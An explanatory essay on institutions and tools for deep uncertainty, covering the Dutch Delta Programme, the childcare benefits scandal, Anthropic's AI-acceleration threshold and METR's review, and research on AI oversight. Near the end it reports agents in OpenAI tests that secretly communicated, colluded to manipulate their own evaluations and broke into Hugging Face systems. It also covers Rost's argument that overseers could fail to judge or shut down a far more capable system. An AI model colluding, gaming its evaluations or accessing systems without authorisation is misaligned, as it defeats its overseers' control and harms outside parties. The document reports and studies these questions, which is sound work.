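A government may fail to use a capability it has on paper, and RAND's "Day After" exercises are one way to test for this. Roger Molander and colleagues developed the format in the early 1990s for nuclear crises and later applied it to cyberattacks. Participants play senior officials responding to a crisis set some years in the future, which the organisers then make worse. Finally, the participants return to the present and discuss what the government should do now to have better choices if such a crisis came. RAND has since used the format for crises involving artificial general intelligence.

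The welfare agency could do the same in an afternoon. Its directors might learn that the system has been rejecting everyone with a foreign bank account for five months, and then that the supplier has gone bankrupt. They would probably find that nobody knows who has the authority to switch the system off. Back in the present, they could assign that authority and require a copy of the software in the next contract.

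Players in an exercise can respond only to the crisis the organisers have written, and one afternoon's decisions are weak evidence of how people would behave under real pressure. There is also no obligation to act on the lessons. In 2016 Britain rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The public inquiry into COVID-19 later found that the government had not made many of the improvements the exercise had shown were needed. An agency could reduce the risk of inaction by assigning each finding to a named official and reporting progress to the council.

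### Citizens chosen by lot

Officials could run all of these arrangements without asking the public what level of error is acceptable. A citizens' assembly or jury puts such questions to ordinary people. The organisers invite people at random, then select from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and other respects. The members hear from experts and interested parties, question them, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. In Fourie's process, by contrast, policymakers, developers and people directly affected all take part.

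In 2019 researchers in England asked two citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, how to choose between an accurate AI system and a less accurate one that could explain itself. The jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanation at least as much weight as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. A law requiring the same degree of explanation everywhere would not fit these preferences well. The welfare agency could put a similar question to a jury, and also ask how many needless suspensions the jurors would accept to catch a fault a month earlier.

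Some assemblies have had real influence. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens drawn by lot has chosen topics for assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations. Letting citizens choose the topic partly addresses Stirling's warning that sponsors can decide the result by framing the question.

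Most assemblies can only advise. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. Amsterdam's Participation Council, though not a random sample, could also only advise when it objected to Smart Check.

A random sample can also leave out the people with the most at stake. If one resident in 30 claims benefits, a randomly chosen panel of 36 has about a 30% chance of including no claimants. The survey by Dong and colleagues suggests that the other members would then overestimate how far claimants accept AI. Organisers can reserve places for claimants, but then the panel will no longer mirror the population, and somebody must decide how many places are fair. The members of a well-chosen panel, like the participants in Fourie's process, may share a mistaken belief about the future and so agree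 on a trigger that goes off too late.

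## What happened where tools and institutions were put to work together?

The Netherlands has two long records of using tools and institutions together. In flood protection, the state combined adaptive planning with a statute and a dedicated budget. In childcare benefits, it combined a risk score with harsh rules and ruined thousands of families. More recently, some AI developers have written triggers into their safety policies, and one trigger has now been activated. Nobody ran any of these programmes with only the tool or only the rules, so we can only make an informed guess about what either would have done alone.

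In *Astrolabes for the Anthropocene*, the legal scholar Alexander Stanley (2025) describes such combinations by comparing exploratory modelling to a cartographer, who maps possible futures, and law, policy and public participation to a navigator, who chooses the course. Established legal principles are the stars the navigator steers by. He thinks lawyers usually treat models as black boxes, and modellers do the same with law, so neither group can correct the other's mistakes.

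### The Dutch Delta Programme

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, because that depends on future emissions and on the Antarctic ice sheet, for which models give different projections. The Dutch also disagree about what to protect, since keeping salt water away from bulb fields may cost more than growing something else there.

After a flood killed 1,836 people in 1953, the Dutch government built the Delta Works, a series of dams and storm barriers. It later set up the Delta Programme to act before the next disaster. Since 2012 a statute has provided for a commissioner, a Delta Fund and an annual programme that the minister must send to parliament. The cabinet may reject the commissioner's advice, but must state how it will take account of it. The commissioner reports on progress every September, and the Delta Programme regularly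 reviews whether the work is on schedule and whether new developments call for changing earlier decisions. A "signal group" of experts from research institutes and government bodies watches for such developments.

One of the Dutch planners' adaptive pathways concerns the Maeslantkering, a pair of gates that can shut the waterway between Rotterdam and the sea. The gates close when forecasters expect the water at Rotterdam to reach three metres above the national reference level. The designers expected a closure about once in ten years, but closures will become more frequent as the sea rises. Each closure stops shipping and holds back river water.

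A simplified calculation shows how quickly the closures could increase. On this coast, a rise of roughly 65 centimetres makes any given storm level about ten times as frequent. If the sea rises by *h* metres, the expected number of closures a year is then:

0.1 × 10^(*h* / 0.65)

| Sea-level rise | Closures at the present level | Closures if the level were half a metre higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 years | 1 in about 60 years |
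| 0.65 m | 1 a year | 1 in about 6 years |
| 1 m | 3 to 4 a year | 1 in about 2 years |
| 1.5 m | about 20 a year | 3 to 4 a year |

If the port can tolerate one closure a year, the switching point is 65 centimetres of sea-level rise. The planners have 65 years if the sea rises by a centimetre a year, and 130 if it rises half as fast. Letting the water rise half a metre higher before closing the gates would move the switching point to 1.15 metres.

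According to the Delta Programme's *Deltaprogramma 2026*, that option would require the authorities to strengthen dykes behind the barrier and keep land free for strengthening them later, and people outside the dykes would have to build higher. The land must stay free for decades even if nobody ever needs it. Analysts can use a model to show that the option is worth keeping, but only a public body can refuse developers permission to build on the land.

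The next step is to replace the present barrier, which officials expect to do between 2070 and 2100. They expect its age to make this necessary before sea-level rise does. They have organised much of their research around water levels instead of years, so when meteorologists revise their climate scenarios, the findings about one metre of sea-level rise still hold and only the expected date of that rise changes.

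The statute has been less successful in securing enough money. According to Delta Programme figures, the fund is expected to have €27.4 billion until 2050 but need €30.8 billion, a shortfall of 11%. Spread evenly, the available money comes to about €1.1 billion a year. The country spends ten times as much, just over €11 billion a year, on flood defences, fresh water and adapting to the climate, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). The fund therefore gives planners some security, but most of the spending depends on other budgets.

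The programme's second six-yearly review started in mid-2023 and ended in September 2026. HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from a water board north of Amsterdam, explains that the review reassessed the main strategies and identified which ones could stay, which needed adjusting and where the government should prepare alternatives. The commissioner, Co Verdaas, concluded that carrying on as before was not an option. As DutchNews reports, he called for:

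- at least twice the present spending, or 2% of national income;
- new pumps at IJmuiden, at a cost of about €2 billion, to push river water out to a higher sea;
- immediate preparations for replacing the Maeslantkering;
- more water storage in the IJsselmeer, the lake that supplies half the country in dry summers;
- different land use where salt or drought makes present farming too difficult.

The review is fairly good evidence that the programme can change its own plans, but weaker evidence that it does so in time. That summer the Rhine had fallen to its lowest level in 80 years, and Verdaas said that even double the spending would not prevent all the damage. Households should expect flooded cellars more often. The main sea defences have held, but they have not yet faced the conditions that worry the planners most. In July 2021 floods in the province of Limburg, mostly along smaller rivers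 and streams, caused several hundred million euros of damage.

If the Netherlands had used pathways without its institutions, it would probably have produced an excellent study but set no land aside. A study without action was the usual result in the 37 infrastructure cases that Bonjean Stanton and Roelich reviewed, where most analysts were demonstrating a method. The institutions would probably still have built strong dykes without pathways, as they had long before, but they might have committed the country too early. In 2008 a government committee recommended letting the IJsselmeer rise by up to 1.5 metres, which would have required costly changes all round the lake. Six years later the Delta Programme chose pumps and a far smaller rise that could wait until after 2050. This postponed the cost of a higher lake, which may still be needed eventually.

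### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The same state handled childcare benefits very differently. The tax administration pays working parents an advance towards childcare costs and settles the final amount later. In 2013 television journalists exposed a gang that had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently. Politicians demanded tougher action, and that year the administration introduced a risk-classification model and created a team to pursue organised fraud.

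The model learned from earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation of the scores, and that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

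The recovery rules did the greatest damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and those who could not prove they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's benefit. For example, if a family had received €12,000 and could not document €300 of its own contribution, the administration could demand all €12,000 back. If it also decided that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused them an affordable payment plan.

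The fraud team often investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency and assumed that about 80% of them were at fault. In 2014, during one investigation that began with an agency in Eindhoven, officials stopped the benefits of some 300 families. Those families came under suspicion because of the agency they used, not an individual score. The model therefore explains only part of the scandal, and the strict recovery rules were already ruining families before it existed.

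Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received almost completely blacked-out pages. Warnings from elsewhere had little effect. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven group in August 2017 and called for compensation. A few months earlier, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax administration, had written in a memo that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

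Several inquiries followed:

| Date | Inquiry | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner | Institutional bias against the Eindhoven group |
| July 2020 | Data Protection Authority | Unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data |
| December 2020 | Parliamentary committee, *Unprecedented Injustice* | Breaches of basic principles of the rule of law, with blame for ministers, officials, parliament and judges |
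| February 2024 | Parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* | The same kind of injustice could happen again |

The government resigned in January 2021. The Data Protection Authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

Compensation has taken years. In 2020 officials put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and that December the government promised each victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The state has also cancelled debts and paid the victims' children between €2,000 and €10,000 each. Parents whose losses exceeded the standard sum could claim more, but this required an individual assessment, and many were still waiting in 2025. The government first set aside €500 million for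 the whole operation, but later estimates of the cost were more than ten times as high.

Very little of this involved deep uncertainty. The administration did not know how many parents were committing fraud, but a random sample of a few hundred files would have given a useful estimate, so this was ordinary risk. The law already banned discrimination. People disagreed about how much effort to put into catching fraud, but nobody needed a forecast to see that reclaiming €12,000 over a missing €300 was disproportionate. It was mostly injustice, and calling it a failure to handle uncertainty would excuse the people responsible.

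Deep uncertainty played a larger part in compensating the victims. Nobody knew how many there were, and a promise of €30,000 changed the number of people who came forward. The government also had to weigh paying quickly, which meant paying some people it owed nothing, against checking carefully, which made genuine victims wait again. It made a fast standard payment and assessed larger losses one by one, but these assessments became a bottleneck.

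A biased model used under fair rules would still have discriminated, because families without Dutch nationality would have faced more checks, but most would have lost only some time and kept their benefits. The harsh rules would have ruined many of the same people even without a model, as they did in the group investigations. In this case the institutions contributed more to the harm than the tool did. That supports the critics who put institutions first, but it also counts against assuming that courts, ministers and elected representatives will restrain a bad system, since they supported this one for years.

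### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety policy with thresholds that work as triggers. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each generation of models helps to build a better one, capabilities could advance faster than anyone can test them. Experts disagree about whether this loop will keep accelerating or run into limits, how to measure it, and how dangerous it would be, so it meets every part of RAND's definition of deep uncertainty.

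*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. Under the first, a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Under the second, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with two years of progress at the baseline rate made in one. The second also requires that automated research plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to accelerate progress further.

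Doubling the pace of progress is very different from doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough derivation. Capabilities depend on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast for the total to advance at double speed. Software improvements in turn need both labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*. In a very simple model, researchers find them at this rate:

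*R* = *L*^½ × *C*^½

If *C* stays on its old trend, doubling *R* requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra adds that easy ideas run out, and estimates that labour would need to increase perhaps tenfold. Staff at Anthropic had informally reported a figure of about twelve. The model is crude, but it shows why a survey of how productive people feel is a poor signpost for this threshold.

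Anthropic relied partly on such a survey in its risk report of February 2026. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the report's section on automated research and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The survey's sample was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before it replaced the researchers.

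Anthropic's next public report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used the private report's numbers to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. METR mainly objected that readers of the public report could not tell how close the result was.

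METR also made its own estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, holding some fifteen interviews and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brought as much progress as about 23 months had before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

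These figures do not settle whether progress had doubled. The interval includes 2, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. The answer could also depend on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the report and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

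Anthropic changed its position in its filings for its stock market flotation. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

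Zinner sees a good reason for letting expectations set off a trigger. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can examine past scores more easily than a forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The material METR could not describe publicly also included forecasts.

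### Who reads the signpost, and who must act?

Anthropic writes the threshold, collects the data, decides whether the threshold has been met and carries out the response. METR checks some of this by invitation and takes no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This concern is sensible, since publishing the methods might worsen the problem the threshold is meant to address. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and the public cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

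The arrangement has other weak points. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might cost it access to companies in future, and disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Still, the evaluators gave the public an outside assessment it would otherwise lack. AI companies themselves have supplied most of the information about their technology's risks, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

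The threshold also commits Anthropic to less than its name might suggest. Having met it, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, do more security research, and test more systematically whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them unilaterally. When it announced that it had met the threshold, it was still working out the implications.

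Twenty days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The sequence does not show that the threshold caused the pause. A pause in general release also does not determine what a company does with models inside its own laboratory, where the acceleration takes place. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also proposes principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and the societies that govern them choose.

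Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to interpret their triggers flexibly. He predicts that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that has technically crossed no threshold. Changing or ignoring a threshold is worrying even if the model really is harmless, because it shows outsiders that the commitment holds only while the company agrees with it.

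Nobody would have been obliged to act on METR's estimate if there had been no threshold. Anthropic had been judging the threshold by staff surveys and by indicators that outsiders never saw, and would probably have continued to do so without the measurements. The combination led to a public admission and closer scrutiny within nine months of the February report. It is too early to say whether this has made anyone safer.

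### Triggers that stop at the company's door

Anthropic's policy covers only Anthropic, but an accident or a rapid acceleration at one company would affect everyone. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. The policies contain clear internal triggers, but each trigger concerns one kind of danger. They have no agreed response to a case that involves several, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety controls in biological laboratories. In a crisis, companies, cloud providers and governments would have to explain their reasoning to each other for the first time.

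Mengesha gives an economic reason for the gap. A company that slows down or keeps emergency staff on standby bears the cost, while everybody shares the benefit, so each company has a reason to leave these precautions to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. He cites experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will contribute. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests that AI developers are in a similar position.

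His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a library of crisis scenarios, and a public authority would keep the registry. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would then do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power. Those that failed to act when their own plans called for it could forfeit a bond.

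If the registry had applied to Anthropic's threshold, the company would have had to decide on its response before the threshold was met. Competitors would also have filed what they would do if Anthropic slowed down. Participants would need to disclose their plans for a dangerous acceleration without having to agree on its probability, an approach similar to the reasoning behind RDM.

However, somebody must determine whether the bond's trigger was met, and a company that stands to lose money would have even more reason to read the evidence favourably or set its triggers too high. The authority would need at least the access METR had, plus the right to demand what Anthropic could decline to provide. Mengesha admits that companies resist precise triggers because they lose flexibility, and he has no trial to report. He argues that transparency alone could improve coordination considerably, even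 if nobody can guarantee compliance. That seems right where the problem is honest mistakes or duplicated effort, but less so where a company is determined to stay ahead.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Delta Programme | Childcare benefits | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the assumptions? | Research institutes and public authorities, mostly in published studies | The tax administration, out of public view | Anthropic |
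| Who can object? | Parliament, local authorities and the public | Parents, before courts that sided with the administration until 2019 | METR, within limits set by Anthropic; the public has no formal route |
| Who watches the signposts? | The signal group and the commissioner | Nobody with both the duty and the power to act | Anthropic, with METR by invitation |
| Who pays for errors? | Taxpayers, and residents and farmers for remaining damage | Parents first, taxpayers years later | Investors for some losses, the public for most of a catastrophe |

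Publication alone would not have protected the Dutch parents, although the first row seems to contrast openness with secrecy. The all-or-nothing rule was public, and judges applied it in open court. The public could not see how officials selected families, or that they assumed most of a suspected group were guilty. Once journalists and members of parliament obtained those facts, the defence of the policy collapsed within about two years.

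The right to object helped most where objectors had some power of their own. Dutch water boards levy taxes and maintain dykes, so the commissioner needs their cooperation. Parents in the childcare benefits case could appeal, but they often had no money for a lawyer, and the court had already accepted the administration's reading of the law. METR has expertise and a public reputation, but it has to ask for access each time.

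Stanley expects that people will increasingly take analyses made for deep uncertainty to court, and mentions a tool that the US Bureau of Reclamation uses to plan the future of the Colorado River. Judges will then have to understand how such models work. They could ask whether the analysts had left out an affected group, or whether a plan imposed burdens out of proportion to its purpose, without having to choose the right forecast. The second question would have shown immediately that the childcare rules were disproportionate. When the Council of State changed its position in 2019, it held that the administration could take account of proportionality, so the principle had been available for years before the judges used it.

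Stanley also notes that impact assessments, which often depend on computer models, are so entrenched in lawmaking that new laws now have to pass them. The danger is that if exploratory models gained the same position, officials might run them as a formality and follow whatever results the modellers supplied. The Delta Programme has partly avoided this because parliament votes on its funding separately, but that is also why the fund is short of money.

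Anthropic both assesses the risks and decides how to act on them. The tax administration did too, which is why Palmen's superiors could set the memo aside. The comparison has limits, since Anthropic invited outside evaluators, who published their criticism, and it reported the threshold itself. But the fullest public statement came in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, while no comparable penalty applied to the safety policy. The legal duty to investors may therefore have led to more disclosure than the company's voluntary commitment to the public.

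Who pays for an error also affects how quickly it is corrected. The tax administration collected money from parents whenever it made this kind of mistake, so it had no financial reason to look for one. The Dutch state pays much of the cost when a dyke fails, so it has an incentive to inspect its dykes. But it pays less of the cost when salt water slowly ruins a farmer's land, and Verdaas is now asking farmers to change their crops. An AI developer could lose its value in a catastrophe, but no company has enough money to compensate for one. Mengesha's bonds could cover a failure to follow a plan, but they would have to be very large to cover the harm itself.

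Three cases are too few to rank these four points. The Delta Programme also has an easier problem, because the sea does not react to the plan or hide from measurement, and it rises slowly enough for a three-year review. By METR's central estimate, Anthropic's models would advance as much in three years as they would have in almost six at the earlier pace.

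## Does more capable AI reduce the need for institutions?

Many procedures exist because people miss things, forget them or take sides. A welfare agency has a second caseworker check a rejection because the first may have overlooked a bank statement. If an AI system overlooked nothing, the agency could drop the check. One view is that better reasoning will make most such safeguards redundant. The opposite view is that institutions will matter more, because once anyone can easily produce a well-argued judgement, it becomes harder to tell which judgements somebody has verified and which people have reason to accept.

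### Better rules or a better model?

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested when a group of AI agents gains more from better rules than from a stronger model. Han defines an institution as a set of rules for routing, admitting, updating and presenting information:

*p*(*t*) = *U*(*p*(*t* − 1), *V*(*r*(*t*)))

Routing rules determine who sees and reports what, which produces the reports *r*(*t*). *V* admits some of them as evidence, and *U* uses that evidence to update the shared record *p*. A presentation rule, Φ, determines the form in which the final decision-maker sees the record. At the welfare agency, these rules would cover which caseworker gets the landlord's letter, whether an anonymous tip goes into the file, whether a new payslip replaces an old one, and what appears on the screen. The rules don't specify who has the right to decide or who answers for the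 result, so Han's definition covers only part of an institutional response.

Han compared agents that followed such rules with a stronger model that had no rules but could make the same number of calls, or separate requests to the model. Other groups voted, debated or simply tried several times. Han also ran versions that kept the procedure but broke the signal it relied on, for instance by making the agents' credentials meaningless. The rules got credit only if breaking the signal removed the gain:

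effect of valid rules = gain from working rules − gain from broken rules

In one task, sixteen cards each held a clue to which of twelve answers was right, and no agent saw enough cards to work out the answer alone. Under the full rules, four agents each read four different cards and copied the clues into a standard form. The system checked each form against its card and put the valid clues into one table for a final agent. The agents used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.58 higher than that of Llama 3.3, which had 70 billion parameters but no rules. The lead was larger in a task where several reports repeated the same plausible mistake, which voting cannot correct.

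| Problem | Comparison | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold scattered clues | 8B model with rules against 70B model without | 0.58 (0.44 to 0.72) |
| Several reports repeat one error | 8B model with rules against 70B model without | 0.68 (0.55 to 0.81) |
| One report contradicts its source | Checking the source against checking only the format | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70) |

The larger model did worse on the first task because of the information it received. When Han gave three agents only two cards each, even the group with rules scored 0.26. Three agents with four cards each, some of them duplicates, scored 0.96, and four agents that together held all sixteen cards scored 1.00. In the comparisons with the 70B model, only the small model had the rules, so the results do not show that a small model is the better choice for an agency that can use both a strong model and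 good rules.

Han also simulated agents that sometimes reported whatever benefited them instead of what they had observed. Auditing a tenth of their reports raised the group's accuracy from 0.265 to 0.535. Without audits, a group whose members observed more accurately reached only 0.400. But if the auditors could not recognise a false report, no level of punishment improved accuracy. The welfare agency is in the same position if it threatens to punish caseworkers for careless rejections but never rechecks a file.

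The agents in this simulation were simple programs designed to respond to incentives. When Han put language models in a similar position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. That is reassuring about those models in that test, but it meant Han could not find out whether audits would change a language model's behaviour.

### When stronger models make the rules redundant

Some of the rules stopped helping once the model was good enough. Han tested three more advanced models on three tasks: keeping a record up to date, using the right expert's evidence, and dealing with self-interested reports. Valid rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat. They didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any task, because it could do the same sorting itself from the raw material.

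Han found something similar in a test of search methods on questions that required two to four linked facts. A hand-built map of how people and places were connected found more of the necessary passages than a keyword search did, by 0.135. A model trained to rank passages beat the map by a further 0.070. But finding better passages did not clearly lead to better answers. Given the same passages, the final model answered slightly better when they were in an ordinary ordered list than in the map's format.

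These results support the expectation that more capable models will make one kind of rule redundant. A strong model that can see both payslips hardly needs an instruction to use the newer one. But Han did not rerun the tasks with scattered clues and shared errors on the three advanced models, and stronger reasoning would not obviously solve them. A better model at the agency still cannot read a tax office document that the agency's system cannot access. If five reports of undeclared work all come from one angry neighbour, the system needs a record of each report's source to detect this.

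Han's main tasks also have known answers, and nobody involved disagrees about what counts as a good one, so they leave out the value disputes that make many public decisions deeply uncertain. The agents are artificial, so the results may not apply to caseworkers, who get tired and have careers to protect. The two Llama models date from 2024, and even the three stronger models are behind today's best. The best current models may make more of the rules redundant. Han did not test rules that give people a say, such as a right of appeal.

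### When competent-looking judgement is cheap

Economists have often described AI as making prediction cheap while human judgement stays scarce. Lovén argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) that this is out of date, because AI now also ranks job applicants, reviews research and drafts legal opinions at almost no cost. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgements that people accept, so they now compete with the technology. Lovén expects four other things to become scarce:

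- verified signal, meaning claims that somebody has actually checked;
- legitimacy, the social authority that makes people accept a judgement;
- authentic provenance, a reliable record of which people, models and data produced it;
- integration capacity, the amount of judgement an institution can delegate to AI before its community stops treating the results as authoritative.

The agency's appeals illustrate the loss of signal. Suppose 300 of 1,000 appeals are justified. When claimants write their own letters, perhaps 80% of the justified appeals and 20% of the others are well argued. Then 240 of the 380 well-argued appeals, or 63%, are justified, and a busy reviewer does well to start with those. If AI writes the letters and 95% of both kinds are well argued, the figure falls to 30%, the same as for all appeals, so the reviewer has to check the facts behind every letter. But the old signal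 was unfair to the 60 people who had a good case and wrote a poor letter. AI helps them, provided the agency can do the extra checking.

Professional licences have a similar problem. A licensed doctor must still sign a diagnosis, but it is unclear what the licence guarantees if a model produced most of the diagnosis. Lovén suggests licensing particular ways of working with AI, or making the person who signs strictly liable for the output. More generally, Lovén wants governments to treat AI policy as the redesign of institutions, and to build verification and provenance systems as shared resources instead of commercial products.

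The essay relies on examples and does not measure how scarce these things have become. It also assumes that checking a judgement will continue to take more work than producing one. This is probably true for a claim about a cash payment that left no record, and certainly true for a forecast about 2060, but it is false for computer-checked mathematical proofs. Integration capacity is the newest of the four ideas and the hardest to define, but Lovén suggests a usable measure. An agency could offer a service run only by people and track how many claimants choose it. A sudden rise would be a signpost that the agency had delegated more than claimants would accept.

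### Safeguards that fail together

Legislators usually know less about monetary policy than the central bankers they oversee, but they can still hold the bankers to account. The bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies, and politicians can appoint a different governor. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that these safeguards work separately. A bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer questions in parliament, and its governor may still lose the job.

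Rost then imagines an AI system whose legal authority is limited, for example to treaty compliance, but whose abilities far exceed those of any human institution. Its overseers might be unable to follow its reasons, judge its testimony or tell whether it should be shut down. All three safeguards need overseers who can evaluate performance independently, so such a large gap in ability would weaken all of them at once. It would also make it harder for citizens to accept the system's reasons and contest its decisions.

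Suppose each of three safeguards misses a serious error 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If they all depend on one ability that overseers lack in 20% of cases, all three miss it in those same cases, which is 25 times as often. A fourth safeguard that depends on the same ability would not lower that rate.

Rost separates reasoning that people cannot inspect from reasoning they could not understand even with full access. Better research tools may solve the first problem. So might a court order if the obstacle is a trade secret, as it was with COMPAS. The second problem would remain, and Rost thinks political theory has no answer to it, because theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and citizens think in roughly comparable ways.

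A critic could object that the result is built in, since Rost takes his standards from democratic theory and applies them to a system that citizens by definition cannot follow. He replies that the standards are not rigged, because they give varied results for existing institutions. But he also calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the safeguards to work, so the joint failure of the safeguards follows largely from the definition. Whether such a gap will open, and in which areas, remains uncertain. It could open early in areas where results take decades to appear and much later in benefit decisions, where a person can still reread the file.

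Overseers might also use other AI systems to close the gap. Rost considers only one system but accepts that several, with different objectives, could check each other. This would help only if the systems made different mistakes. Otherwise the overseers would face Han's problem of many reports that share the same error.

### Institutions for autonomous agents

AI agents increasingly deal with each other, and better individual agents do not guarantee a better group. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised way to communicate, and their ability to cooperate made them both more capable and more dangerous. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and organised attempts to manipulate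 their own evaluations. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests.

Törnberg proposes seven principles for governing such groups and applies them to scientific research by AI agents:

| Principle | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to shared work | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others | Superficial reviews and collusion |
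| Authority is accountable | Editors keep their role only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Established editors entrench themselves |
| Different functions stay separate | One process assesses whether a paper is sound, another whether it matters | Poor coordination |
| Judgements stay independent | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing others' | Similar models still share errors |
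| Members can correct errors | The journal rewards replications and marks disputed findings | Endless or tactical challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose research goals and agents choose methods | Agents pursue only what is measurable |
| Rules change with experience | Researchers compare rules and revise them | Agents develop informal ways round them |

Törnberg would test the principles by putting matched populations of agents under different rules, with the same models, tasks and resources. Nobody can do this with human societies, which always differ in other ways. He runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies five of the principles, but he does not yet report results from it. Such experiments could show whether agents stick to a goal, but not whether people should have given them that goal.

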